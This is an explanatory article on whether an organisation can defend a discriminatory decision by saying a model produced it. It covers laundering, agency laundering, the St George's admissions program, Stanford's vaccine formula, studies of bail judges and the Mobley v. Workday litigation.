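# Using a model's output as a defence against charges of discrimination

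## What the defence claims and how discrimination is proved

Lenders, employers, landlords and healthcare providers often use statistical models and AI systems to help them make decisions about people. An organisation accused of discrimination may respond with the model defence, the claim that a decision was not discriminatory, or not the decision-maker's fault, because a model produced or supported it. Critics call this practice laundering, meaning the use of a model, knowingly or not, to give a discriminatory decision an apparently neutral justification.

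Suppose a bank refuses a Black applicant a mortgage, an employer rejects a 58-year-old woman without an interview, and a hospital leaves a disabled patient out of an extra-care programme. All three complain, and each is told that a model scored them lower. Even if this is true, how far it answers the complaint depends on where the score came from and what the law requires each side to prove.

### From past records to a decision

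A model of this kind starts from records of past cases. A lender might have 50,000 old loans on file, each with the borrower's income, debts and payment history, and a note of whether the borrower defaulted. The developer, the organisation that builds the model, picks the quantity to predict (here, default), which is the target variable. The facts about each borrower are the inputs. In a simple model the score is a weighted sum:

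score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Each x is an input and each w is a weight. In training, a computer searches for the weights that bring the scores as close as possible to what happened in the old cases. It tries some weights, measures the error, adjusts the weights to reduce it, and repeats. Larger models replace the sum with a far more complicated calculation, but developers still fit them by comparing their outputs with examples.

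The deployer, the organisation that uses the model on real people, turns a score into a decision by choosing a cut-off. If the model puts an applicant's chance of default at 7%, a lender that refuses everyone above 10% will make the loan, but a lender that refuses everyone above 5% won't. Both can truthfully report that they followed the same model. People chose the target, the records, the inputs and the cut-off, and a complaint of discrimination can be about any of them.

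### Treatment, impact and the burden of proof

Discrimination law protects characteristics such as race, sex, age and disability, and it can be broken in two main ways. Disparate treatment, called direct discrimination in European and British law, means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic. Disparate impact, which is close to indirect discrimination in Europe and Britain, means unjustified harm to a protected group from a rule that is neutral on its face. The lecture slides *How Machines Learn to Discriminate* (Barocas, 2019) label disparate treatment "formal" and "intentional", and disparate impact "unjustified" and "avoidable". A rule that names the characteristic is therefore disparate treatment even if nobody meant any harm, and so is a neutral-looking rule adopted to keep a group out. In a disparate impact case, the claimant need not prove a motive, and the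 dispute is over whether the harm was justified and whether the organisation could have avoided it.

Even alphabetical order can do this sort of harm. *Fuck the Algorithm* (Stinson, 2022) describes how Toronto-area school boards sorted children into online classes by surname in 2020, then fell behind in hiring teachers. Classes at the end of the alphabet started two weeks late, and the overwhelming majority of pupils whose surnames began with Z were Chinese-Canadian. Stinson calculated from the 2000 US census that 6.8% of people who identified as Asian or Pacific Islander had surnames beginning with X, Y or Z, compared with 0.75% of white people. The first letter of a surname was therefore a proxy, meaning an input or combination of inputs that stands in for a protected characteristic. Stinson also saw students sorted by surname for university exams, which did no harm because every hall had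 the same desks and lighting.

A US disparate impact case has three steps. Barocas and the lawyer Andrew Selbst described them to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, in testimony published as *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (2015).

1. The claimant shows that a practice causes a disparity. Say an employer's screening model passes 60 of every 100 men who apply and 30 of every 100 women.
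2. The defendant justifies the practice. Under Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, it must be "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
3. The claimant can still win by showing a less discriminatory alternative, meaning another practice or model that serves the same legitimate purpose with a smaller gap between groups.

The three steps explain why the model defence has any force, regardless of which US statutes support such a claim in 2026. Barocas and Selbst found courts "all over the map" on how strict to be at step two. Some wanted a "manifest relationship" between the trait and the job, and others wanted a significant correlation with job performance. Federal guidelines treat a screening model as a selection procedure, which the employer must validate with evidence that its scores correlate with job performance or with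 a trait that matters to the job, such as honesty.

But training a model consists of finding correlations like these. Barocas and Selbst's *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, first posted in 2014 and published in the *California Law Review* in 2016, concluded that Title VII "would appear to bless" a model's use unless someone has a practical way to show that the correlations are spurious, even when they reflect old prejudice. Much then depends on whether the trait was worth predicting. Their testimony gives the example of an employer who rejects a candidate because a Google search for the name brought up an advertisement hinting at a criminal record. If a criminal record has no bearing on the job, the employer will struggle to justify the rejection, whether or not an algorithm was involved.

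### Where the charge of laundering comes from

*Data Mining and the Discourse on Discrimination*, an early survey by Barocas, collected what journalists, regulators and advocates were saying about data mining, the search for useful patterns in large datasets. Barocas found that they used the word "discrimination" for three rather different complaints: that firms could discriminate on purpose and hide it, that flawed data and bad inferences produced avoidable errors, and that even accurate predictions could keep existing inequality going.

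The phrase comes from the programmer and essayist Maciej Ceglowski, who told a conference of social scientists in Berkeley in June 2016 that "machine learning is like money laundering for bias". Idle Words' *The Moral Economy of Tech* (2016), the text of his talk, argues that programmers had found a way to disclaim responsibility. People could accuse them of rigging an ordinary algorithm, but a trained model gives existing arrangements "the aura of logical inevitability". A later, harsher version, which the programmer Simon Willison (2019) posted on his blog, is aimed at lenders. It accuses firms that dislike the limits on discrimination of using machine learning so that they can escape the rules and blame the mathematics. Because this version alleges intent, a claimant who makes it in court has to prove much more than the 2016 charge would require, since that charge can be true even of a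 firm full of well-meaning people.

"Mathwashing" is a sister word. Zona-M's *Always beware of mathwashing!* (2020) quotes a definition of it as the misconception that "because math is involved, algorithms are automatically neutral", which lets companies avoid responsibility by hiding behind them. Stinson takes the underlying argument apart. Algorithms are maths, it goes, and maths is objective, so algorithms are morally neutral. That works for bare operations: nobody can sensibly accuse alphabetical order of anything. It fails once someone uses alphabetical order to hand out scarce teachers. (A related charge, agency laundering, is about shifting responsibility rather than disguising bias.)

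The worry has lasted, and people who think models are useful can share it. Quanta Magazine's *He Protects Privacy and AI Fairness With Statistics* (2023) reports that the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan welcomes advances in AI but warns that such systems can become tools to justify discrimination. Such warnings are not evidence about a particular lender. Supporting the charge requires an explanation of how discrimination could get into a model when nobody put it there.

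### How bias enters without intent

Barocas and Selbst's account, which their testimony states plainly, begins with the target variable. No database has a column for "good employee", so someone has to choose a measurable substitute, such as sales, length of service or a supervisor's rating. Reasonable people would choose different measures, and the choice can change how much a protected group is affected.

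Training data can be flawed in two ways. Past judgements may carry prejudice. If an employer has consistently rejected graduates of women's colleges or historically Black colleges, a model trained on those decisions will learn to reject them too. If managers marked down disabled staff who worked as well as everyone else, the training procedure cannot detect the error, because it takes the records as correct. The sample may also be skewed, even if nobody is prejudiced. If the files include only a few older workers, who did well with different credentials from their younger colleagues, the model will mostly learn to reward the younger workers' credentials. Barocas retells Kate Crawford's example of Street Bump, a Boston app that used the sensors in residents' phones to find potholes. It was likely to under-report them in poorer districts, where fewer people owned smartphones.

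The choice of inputs can also disadvantage protected groups. A university's reputation tells an employer little about a candidate's skill, but it is free to look up. Members of some protected groups graduate from famous universities at lower rates, so a model that relies on reputation will wrongly pass over more of them. More detailed information can fix this, but it costs more to obtain. Barocas and Selbst acknowledge that new sources of data had already helped some employers find good candidates whom others missed, and had made their workforces more diverse.

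Proxies are a difficult case because a model that uses them may have no flaw. Evolv, which built tools to predict which employees would quit, found that the distance between home and work was one of the best predictors. Because American neighbourhoods are racially segregated, distance can also track race. Evolv dropped it, while other companies kept using it. Barocas and Selbst saw no obvious way to decide how closely an input must track race before it becomes worrying, or how useful it must be to justify using it anyway. They divide discriminatory models into those that are "not good enough" and those that are "too good". A claimant can, at least in theory, challenge an inaccurate model at step two. An accurate model that picks up a real and unequal distribution of some trait is much harder to challenge, and disparate impact doctrine does not fit it well.

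Laundering can also be deliberate. In masking, someone who intends to discriminate hides the intent behind a model. A lender might guess applicants' race from the music they listen to and refuse loans on that basis, an example Barocas took from the conference organiser Alistair Croll. Barocas and Selbst thought the danger real but less pressing than unintended bias, because employment discrimination was already so hard to prove that a bigoted employer would gain little from hiding it in an expensive and complicated way. Their point about proof still seems right, but their point about expense looks weaker than it did in 2015, since building a model has become much cheaper.

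### St George's Hospital Medical School

The clearest case, at St George's in London, predates Ceglowski's phrase by thirty years. The school had around 2,000 applicants a year for 150 places. Geoffrey Franglen, a member of staff, wrote a program to do the first sift, hoping to save work and make selection more consistent. *A Blot on the Profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), an editorial in the *British Medical Journal*, reports that he studied how the selectors chose and adjusted the program until, by 1979, its gradings correlated 90–95% with theirs. By 1982 it was doing all the initial selection. The national application form did not ask about race, so the school deduced it from surname and place of birth. Women and ethnic minority applicants had a lower chance of an interview regardless of academic merit, and as many as 60 people a year may have missed one purely because of their sex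 or race.

For years the discrimination was very hard to see. A senior committee reviewed the program before the school formally adopted it and found nothing wrong, as the whistleblower Joe Collier (2020) recounts in *A racist episode*. In 1984 William Evans, a junior administrator, reported the discrimination to his line manager, who told him to keep it confidential. Collier, a senior lecturer, wrote several letters to the dean asking how the school chose its students. He got one written reply, which did not address his concerns, and was told in a corridor that he would not understand the computer program.

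The discrimination was not visible in the student numbers either. The share of minority students means little without their share among applicants, which nobody was collecting. About 12% of St George's students had non-European names, against 5% at Westminster Medical School, and Times Higher Education's *Figure it out* observes that the school appeared to have no problem.

In November 1986 Collier happened to pass an open door and saw Evans processing applications. Collier asked him to enter a candidate as male and Caucasian, and the program gave a score of 19. He then asked Evans to change the same candidate to female and non-Caucasian, and the score became 37. Lower scores were better, so 19 meant an interview and 37 meant rejection. Franglen walked in, heard Collier call the program illegal, and answered, "It used to be worse". The next day Collier and his colleague Aggrey Burke wrote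 to the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body then responsible for enforcing British race discrimination law. In February 1988 the commission found that the school had directly discriminated on racial grounds. It chose not to issue a formal notice against the school, which had cooperated fully and offered places to three applicants it had turned away.

The program hid the selectors' prejudices in a number that most staff took on trust, but it also made the bias possible to prove. Anyone with access could change an applicant's race and sex, hold everything else fixed, and see how the number changed. No one can do that to a human selector. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) argue in *Discrimination In The Age Of Algorithms* that the ambiguity of human decisions often makes it extraordinarily hard to establish whether anyone has discriminated. Collier's test removed that ambiguity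 with two keystrokes, though he needed luck to get access. The test also relied on the program having explicit entries for race and sex, which a model that works through proxies doesn't have.

Lowry and Macpherson stressed that the program added no bias of its own and only copied what the selectors were already doing. This is true but a poor excuse, since the old selection was also discriminatory. It does help explain how so many people could feel that the matter had nothing to do with them. In *Discrimination by Database*, a review of Barocas and Selbst's article, Grimmelmann (2014) wrote that "individual acts of invidious discrimination dissolve into the dataset". The commission did not accept ignorance as an excuse and held that everyone who takes part in computer-assisted selection has a responsibility to find out what the program contains.

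### Five claims in one defence

"The model scored them lower" usually bundles together several claims, and each needs different evidence. St George's could have made most of them.

- "We did not decide." The program, after all, did the first sift. The evidence that matters here is who chose the target and the cut-off, and who could overrule the score.
- "The model does not see race", or sex, age or disability. The application form had no question about race, yet race went into the score.
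- "It is accurate." The program matched the selectors very closely, which made it an accurate copy of their prejudice. Accuracy is always accuracy about some target.
- "Nothing better was available." This is the third step of a disparate impact case, and it is hard to believe from anyone who never looked. St George's could at least have tried the program with race and sex taken out.
- "It passed an audit." A senior committee had looked at the program and approved it.

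An organisation can be right about one of these claims and wrong about another. A lender whose model predicts default well, and who searched properly for alternatives, may have a strong answer to a complaint even if its claim not to have made the decision has no merit. Anyone judging the defence therefore has to test each claim separately, starting with whether an organisation that relies on a model can deny responsibility for the result.

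## Whether relying on a model excuses the person who relies on it

The simplest version of the excuse is to blame the computer. In 1996, long before most lenders or employers used machine learning, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called this "the computer as scapegoat" and listed it among four barriers to accountability. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, updates the argument. The excuse sounds plausible because computers now do work that people in positions of responsibility used to do. If applicants used to blame the loan officer, it seems natural to blame whatever replaced the loan officer.

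According to the argument against the excuse, someone is to blame for a harm only if they caused it through some fault. A computer can cause harm, but it can't be at fault, because it has no intentions and cannot answer for what it does. Nissenbaum compared it to the bullet in a shooting, which plays an active part in the death without intending anything. If anyone is to blame for a discriminatory score, then, it is a person or an organisation.

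The argument that a computer, like a bullet, cannot be blamed for the harm it does is sound, but it does not show that any particular person is to blame. The comparison makes this easy to miss, because a bullet is usually fired by someone who knew what would follow. An employer that buys a screening model and trusts it may be more like a courier who delivers a parcel without knowing what is inside.

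Even people who know how programs work sometimes slip into treating computers as agents. Friedman and Millett (1995) interviewed 29 male computer science undergraduates for *It's the Computer's Fault*, and 83% attributed decision-making or intentions to computers.

### Agency laundering

*Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* (Rubel, Castro and Pham, 2021) explains more exactly what is wrong with the excuse. In its first example, which involves no computer, the chair of a university department wants to abolish a subject and has the power to do it, but would rather not anger the colleagues who teach it. The chair therefore appoints a committee of people known to want the same thing. When the colleagues complain, the chair replies that the committee decided.

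Rubel and his co-authors call this agency laundering, and they define it by five conditions, all of which must hold:

1. The agent is morally responsible for some area of activity, as the chair is for the curriculum.
2. The agent ensures that something else (a person, a process or a model) plays a causal part in what happens there.
3. The agent credits it, openly or by implication, with qualities such as neutrality or reliability.
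4. This obscures how far the agent caused the result.
5. The agent therefore fails to account properly for events the agent is responsible for.

The fifth condition matters most. Suppose the chair can foresee the same result but appoints a committee out of a real commitment to running the department democratically. The first four conditions may still hold, but the chair now owes the colleagues only an explanation of why there is a committee, and can give it honestly.

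The Houston school district used a statistical system called EVAAS to help decide which teachers to fire. The district, which was responsible for hiring and firing, defended the scores as a reliable measure of students' progress. But students' progress is not the same as a teacher's contribution to it. The American Statistical Association had pointed out in 2014 that most studies find teachers have only a marginal effect on the test scores that such systems use. By praising the system for measuring progress, the district drew attention away from its own choice to fire people over something they may not have controlled. It told those teachers that they were ineffective, which was probably untrue of many of them. They could not easily check their scores, because recalculating one meant recalculating all the others.

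The verdict on Houston seems right, but the test is limited. Agency laundering is a wrong in how someone accounts for a decision, and a decision can be bad or discriminatory without it. If the district had openly admitted that it was firing people on a poor measure because a better one cost too much, it would arguably have passed the test, and the teachers would have been no better off.

Agency laundering can also occur where nobody alleges discrimination, unlike the "money laundering for bias" in Ceglowski's talk. Rubel and colleagues treat bias laundering as one variety of agency laundering. Masking is narrower in another way, since it requires intent to discriminate, whereas their definition of agency laundering seems to allow a person to do it inadvertently. They leave open how much the lack of intent would matter morally.

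Rubel and his co-authors give the Wisconsin case of *Loomis* as an example of a court that avoided the charge. The sentencing judge had referred to a score from COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, but also gave independent reasons based on the defendant's conduct and history. The state's supreme court upheld the sentence on that ground and held that scores could not determine whether to imprison someone or for how long. Rubel and his co-authors admit that the judge might have been rationalising a conclusion the score had already suggested. This weakens their example, because anyone who has seen a score can usually find other reasons that agree with it.

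### When ignorance is a good answer

The first of the five conditions assumes that the agent is morally responsible, which someone who relies on a model may deny. Rubel and colleagues hold that moral responsibility requires a role or general duty, a causal part in the outcome, and the capacity to be responsible, which includes access to the relevant information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* gives a similar list and notes that people tend to excuse someone who could not have known that an action would lead to harm. A person who could not have discovered that a model was biased, or had no power to do anything about it, is not laundering agency by saying so.

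A recruiter at a large firm might get a ranked list each morning, have ten minutes to go through it, never see the people at the bottom and have no way to look inside the model. It would be unfair to hold this recruiter responsible for the ranking. Madeleine Elish, whose work Rubel and his co-authors discuss, coined the phrase "moral crumple zone" to describe how a person close to a machine can take the blame for a whole system. A firm that blames its recruiter may be laundering its own agency, using the recruiter as the chair used the committee.

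The firm itself might make the same plea. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that nobody is responsible for what some learning systems do, because they change as they operate in ways nobody can predict, and so nobody has enough control over them. He called this a "responsibility gap". One of his examples is a toy that learns its way around a new home and injures a child.

Rubel and colleagues answer by looking at an earlier act. Suppose the manufacturer chose to sell the toy without fully testing whether it could knock over a toddler. The manufacturer may have been unable to foresee how the toy would move on the day, but it can still be asked to explain that choice. If it answers that machine learning is opaque, it is using the responsibility gap to launder its agency. Rubel and colleagues don't settle whether any genuine gaps exist.

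The same reasoning applies to ignorance. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described a ship's captain who gets drunk and wrecks his ship. The captain may have been incapable of steering by then, but that is a poor excuse when he chose to drink. An employer is in much the same position if it signs a contract forbidding it to test a model, then pleads that it couldn't have known what the model was doing. If it suspected a problem and preferred not to look, its ignorance is wilful. If it never considered the possibility, it may only have been careless, which is usually less bad but is still a fault in an organisation whose job includes treating applicants fairly.

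So the two sides disagree less about principle than about facts. One is whether anyone had warned the organisation. The dean of St George's had several letters from Joe Collier, so he could hardly say that the question had never come up. Another is whether the organisation could have checked the model, and how much time and money that would have taken. Comparing the results for men and women takes little of either if the records exist, while finding a subtle proxy may take a specialist and months of work. The sides may also dispute whether the organisation could have changed the model, overruled it or stopped using it, and whether a reasonable check would have found the problem. If a reasonable check would not have found it, failing to check may still have been careless, but it did not cause the harm.

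What counts as a reasonable check also changes over time. Nissenbaum's list of barriers includes "bugs", the idea that software errors are a natural hazard for which nobody is responsible. Cooper and colleagues point out that as tools improve, an error that once seemed inevitable can become plain negligence. They also warn that machine learning has made the excuse more believable, because every statistical model makes some mistakes. If developers promise that a skin cancer detector will be right 94% of the time, they can say they expected the other 6% of its diagnoses to be wrong. That may be a fair answer for a single wrong diagnosis, but it is a much worse one if most of the mistakes fall on patients with dark skin and nobody checked whether they did.

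### Stanford's vaccine formula

In December 2020 Stanford Medicine, in California, used a formula to decide which of its staff would get its first 5,000 doses of COVID-19 vaccine. It designated only seven doses for its residents (doctors in training), although it had about 1,300 of them and many were treating COVID patients (Caroline Chen, *Only Seven of Stanford's First 5,000 Vaccines Were Designated for Medical Residents*, ProPublica, 2020). In a letter to the hospital's leaders, the residents complained that the list included senior faculty who had worked from home since March.

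Guo and Hao (2020) described the formula for MIT Technology Review in *This is the Stanford vaccine algorithm that left out frontline doctors*. It was a points system that used no machine learning. Staff got more points the older they were, with extra points for anyone over 65 or under 25, which did little for residents, who are mostly between those ages. They also got points for their job, based on how common COVID was among people in the same role and department and on the role's share of the hospital's tests. The remaining points came from state public health guidelines. The formula did not count contact with infected patients, so an infection caught at home raised a group's priority as much as one caught on a ward. According to a chief resident's email, residents also scored low because they had no fixed location to enter into the calculation.

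Ethicists and infectious disease experts had worked on the algorithm for weeks. When residents protested in the hospital, one of its directors told them that the algorithm "clearly didn't work right". Stanford later apologised, accepted responsibility and promised to revise the plan. But the formula had worked as designed, because people had decided that it should favour older staff and leave out exposure to patients.

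Quite possibly, none of them meant to exclude residents, and for a while they may not have known that they had. But they could have found out by counting the residents on the list. In their letter, the residents said that, as they understood it, leaders had identified the error on the Tuesday and decided not to fix it before announcing the plan on the Friday. If that is right, leaders cannot excuse those three days by saying they didn't know.

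This was mainly a dispute about seniority, which is not a protected characteristic. Age was an input, but US federal law on age discrimination at work protects people aged 40 and over, whom the formula tended to favour. The case is relevant because the excuse was offered even for an "algorithm" simple enough to work through by hand. A 2021 editorial in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine similarly complained that everyone blamed the algorithm behind disputed British school results, although people had specified how it should behave.

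### Whether observers accept the excuse

Blaming a model can persuade people even when it is a bad excuse. Bonezzi and Ostinelli (2021), in *Can Algorithms Legitimize Discrimination?*, found that people were less likely to see bias in a decision that produced racial or gender disparities when an algorithm made it than when a person did. Participants tended to assume that an algorithm applies the same rules to everyone. Members of the disadvantaged groups showed the same pattern.

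The most detailed evidence comes from *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination* (Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, 2022). In its main test, 770 Americans read about a technology company that hired almost no women because the first stage of its screening gave women lower ratings. Half were told that an algorithm did the rating, and half that a human resources specialist did. Average outrage was 61 out of 100 for the algorithm and 73 for the human, a gap of a little under half a standard deviation (d = 0.42). Participants thought the algorithm was less motivated by prejudice, and this difference statistically accounted for the gap in outrage. A first sample of 240 had produced no significant result, so the researchers registered a larger one and collected more data. The effect was smaller (d = 0.26) in a UK sample of 1,503 people chosen to resemble the population.

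Among 155 employees of Norwegian technology firms, those who rated their own knowledge of AI highest showed the largest gap.

But much of this outrage was directed at the discriminatory act, and a company that blames a model cares more about what people think of the company. Bigman and colleagues' results on this are mixed. In a study of 458 people, outrage at the company after the discrimination came to light was 65 where it had used an algorithm and 60 where it had used a person, but the difference was not significant. These participants had disliked the use of an algorithm from the start. In another study, people compared two companies that had discriminated and judged the one that used an algorithm slightly less harshly (54 against 60). In a further experiment, people were less likely to hold a company legally liable if an algorithm had discriminated.

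*People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022) reports the opposite result. Across four studies, 1,252 participants saw algorithms as more motivated by sexism than a human who committed the same discriminatory act. It is hard to say which finding would hold in a real dispute. The details of the story clearly matter a lot, because when Bigman and colleagues told people that the algorithm came from a firm known for treating women badly, outrage was as high as it was for a human.

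These experiments also leave out most of what happens in a real case. Participants read a few paragraphs that present the discrimination as fact, usually established by an audit, whereas in court the parties often dispute whether it occurred. In the experiments, nobody cross-examines the company or asks what it knew. The studies show that blaming an algorithm can soften people's first reaction, but not how much of that effect would remain after a week of evidence.

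Delegating to a machine may also change how people behave. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis et al., 2025) reports 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants. In one task, people reported die rolls and earned more for higher numbers. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, but only 12–16% were when they instead gave a machine a general goal, somewhere between accuracy and profit. They could get the dishonest result without stating a lie. Cheating at dice is very different from rejecting job applicants, but a manager who tells a vendor to "improve retention" and asks no more questions is in a rather similar position.

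### Bail judges and the value of cover

The best field evidence is about judges. When someone is arrested in Kentucky, a judge decides within about a day, in a phone call lasting a few minutes, whether to require money for release. From March 2011 judges could hear a risk level (low, moderate or high) from a simple points-based tool that predicted whether the defendant would be rearrested or miss court. In June 2011 a new law added a recommendation not to require money from anyone at low or moderate risk, while the method of calculating risk stayed the same.

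*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) used this change to separate two explanations in about 131,000 cases. If a recommendation only passes on a prediction, adding one should change nothing, because judges already had the prediction. If it also makes a mistake less damaging to the judge, who can point to the recommendation when a released defendant commits a crime, lenient decisions should rise for low- and moderate-risk defendants and stay flat for high-risk defendants. Lenient decisions for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by about 15 percentage points from a base of 31%.

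Part of that rise might have come from judges who had ignored the risk levels until the law made them compulsory. To find out how common that was, Albright looked at the line between low and moderate risk, where the level changes but the recommendation does not, and estimated that judges had already been using the levels in about 80% of cases. Albright then compared cases just either side of the line between moderate and high risk, where the recommendation stops, before and after the law. After correcting for cases in which judges had not used the levels, Albright estimated that the recommendation itself raised the rate of lenient bail in these borderline cases by 4.6 to 6.2 percentage points, an increase of 30–40% on the base rate of 16%.

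The effect looks solid, but the explanation is less certain. Albright used a model of judges' incentives to infer that they were seeking cover, which nobody observed directly. The recommendation came from the state legislature, and a judge who departed from it had to give a reason, if only a couple of words. Some judges may have followed it because they thought the legislature wanted them to, or because doing so was easier. The wording of the claim has also softened. Albright's 2024 abstract referred to "reputational cover", while the version on the Minneapolis Fed's page for the paper refers only to changing the cost of certain decisions.

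Evidence from judicial elections fits the idea that people follow a model's recommendations to protect themselves from blame. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, and returned to their usual behaviour soon afterwards.

Other evidence suggests that recommendations influence judges less. A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) found that reforms in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration rates and that judges varied enormously in how closely they followed the tools. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, also describes frequent overrides. These findings don't contradict Albright, who measured the first bail decision rather than incarceration rates. They do mean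 that a judge who follows a recommendation usually has a real choice.

Judges can discriminate in how they use that choice. According to slides for an earlier version of Albright's study, judges departed from the lenient recommendation more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk score. A judge who did this could not blame the tool for the difference, since it had recommended leniency for both.

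## Establishing who made the decision

Anyone testing the claim "we did not decide" has to trace one applicant's file back from the rejection and identify who made each choice.

1. Who chose the target variable and the training records? Usually the developer did, although some models learn from the deployer's own past hires or loans.
2. Who chose the inputs? A deployer can often switch some of them off, or add a questionnaire that feeds into the score.
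3. Who set the cut-off? The software's settings may show who entered it and when. If it was the developer's default, the deployer still accepted it.
4. What happened to people below the cut-off? Someone may have read their applications, or the software may have sent the rejections by itself. It helps to compare the times at which an application arrived, a member of staff opened it and the rejection went out.
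5. Who could overrule the score, and how often did anyone do it?

The answers to most of the first three questions will be in the contract and the settings. The last question is harder because almost any deployer can truthfully say that a human has final authority over the decision.

### Telling a review from a formality

In an invented example, two firms use the same screening model. Each gets 1,000 applications, the model recommends rejecting 600, and a recruiter has to confirm every rejection. To test its recruiters, each firm also adds 50 applications from people who clearly meet the requirements and attaches a false recommendation to reject each one.

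| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Real rejections the model recommended | 600 | 600 |
| Rejections the recruiters reversed | 6 (1%) | 72 (12%) |
| Average time on each file | 8 seconds | 4 minutes |
| False recommendations caught, out of 50 | 1 | 38 |

Firm A's recruiters got through 600 people in 80 minutes and missed nearly all the planted errors. Regardless of the firm's policy, the model and the person who set its cut-off made those decisions. Firm B's recruiters spent 40 hours on the same task and caught about three-quarters of the errors, so the firm can fairly say that its recruiters made the decisions.

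The planted files matter because a low reversal rate proves little on its own. If the model is very good, even a careful recruiter will nearly always agree with it. A high reversal rate doesn't prove that the review was fair, either. Suppose the 600 were half men and half women, and Firm B's 72 reversals went to 60 men and 12 women. The recruiters would then have reversed the model's decision for 20% of the men and 4% of the women, and the firm could not blame the model for that gap.

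Experiments suggest that reviewers often follow a biased recommendation. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues had 528 people choose between job candidates with the help of a simulated AI. Without the AI, or with one that had no racial preference, participants picked candidates of each race at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, participants chose that group's candidates up to 90% of the time. However, they did not have to work with the people they picked.

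*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), by Gaudeul and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, is harder to dismiss on that ground. They tested 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany on hiring and lending decisions, and found them as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as a fair one. Neither study can show what a particular employer's recruiters did. The employer's own override records are much better evidence of that, and the studies' results are a good reason to ask for them.

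### Mobley v. Workday

The most closely watched case on who made the decision is against a developer, Workday, which sells software that employers use to collect and sort job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, has a finance degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college. He says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's screening tools and been rejected every time. One of the jobs, at Hewlett Packard, allegedly had the same requirements as the contract work he was already doing there. He sent another application at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected by 1:50 a.m. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers.

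Judge Rita Lin dismissed his first complaint but gave him leave to amend it. On 12 July 2024, she let the main part of the amended complaint proceed in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). Federal employment discrimination statutes apply to employers and define an employer to include "any agent of" one. Lin held that a company can be an agent if employers delegate to it a job they traditionally do themselves, such as rejecting applicants. It makes no difference whether the company uses software or staff to do that job.

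Workday argued that the word "agent" makes employers liable for what their agents do, but does not make the agents themselves liable. At the hearing, Lin posed a hypothetical in which a vendor knowingly sells a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, and the employers who buy it don't know this. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would be liable for intentional discrimination only if it knew about the screening. On Workday's reading, nobody would be liable in that case, and companies could avoid liability by saying they had handed the function to someone else.

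But Lin did not treat every software company as an agent. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and rejects everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker has taken no part in deciding whom to hire. Workday's tools, as Mobley described them, recommend some candidates and reject others, so they do take part in the decision.

The judge relied on Mobley's description because a judge has to assume at this stage that the complaint is true. That assumption may not hold. The 1:50 a.m. rejection suggests that no person read the application, but it does not show whose rule rejected it. If the employer had told the software to refuse anyone without a certain licence, Workday would look much more like the spreadsheet company.

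Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, leaving those of disparate impact. Mobley had argued that Workday knew about the effects of its tools, but knowing that a policy will hurt a group is not the same as intending to hurt it. He can ask to bring the dismissed claims back if Workday's documents show intent. Lin also rejected his alternative theory that Workday is an employment agency, because he had found the jobs himself.

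#### Who counts as "denied a recommendation"

On 16 May 2025 Lin provisionally let the age claim proceed as a collective action, which other people can choose to join. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) covers people aged 40 and over who have applied through Workday's platform since 24 September 2020 and "were denied employment recommendations".

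Workday replied that it makes no recommendations, so nobody could belong to the collective. Lin pointed to Workday's own description of a feature called Candidate Skills Match, which compares an application with the job posting and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Someone who got a "low" could count as having been denied a recommendation. She left the parties to work out whether a "fair" would count too. As in the spreadsheet example, applicants screened purely on the employer's chosen criteria are treated differently, and the collective excludes them.

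Workday also told the court that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its platform in the period. That number includes applications from people of every age and to employers who never switched on an AI feature, so people who have since quoted it as the size of the case are overstating it. Lin called it a rough estimate that ignored the limits in her definition. The order's only immediate effect was that possible members would be told about the case and could join. In July 2025 Lin added two features from HiredScore, a company Workday had bought the year before. Spotlight measures how well an application fits a job, and Fetch finds past applicants for recruiters.

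#### The rulings of 2026

Workday next argued that the federal age discrimination statute lets employees, but not job applicants, bring disparate impact claims. Two federal appeals courts agree with it. HR Dive (2026) reports that Lin disagreed and let the age claim continue on 6 March 2026, but dismissed some Californian claims and one plaintiff's disability claim, which the plaintiffs could amend. The lawyer Heather Bussing thought the press had made too much of the order, and summarised it in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* as "not much, carry on". In early July Lin refused to let Workday appeal immediately on the age question because she thought an appeal would not end the case any sooner (Mealey's, *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit*, 2026).

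On 22 June Lin allowed the revised Californian claims to proceed, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its headquarters in the state. According to *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, she also held that under Californian law an agent is liable for its own conduct, whether or not its customers are liable. She also allowed the revised disability claim, which alleges that the tools pick up proxies for illness, such as medical leave. She threw out a new claim on behalf of Asian American applicants and a theory that Workday was liable for how it hired its own staff, because the plaintiffs had no permission to add either.

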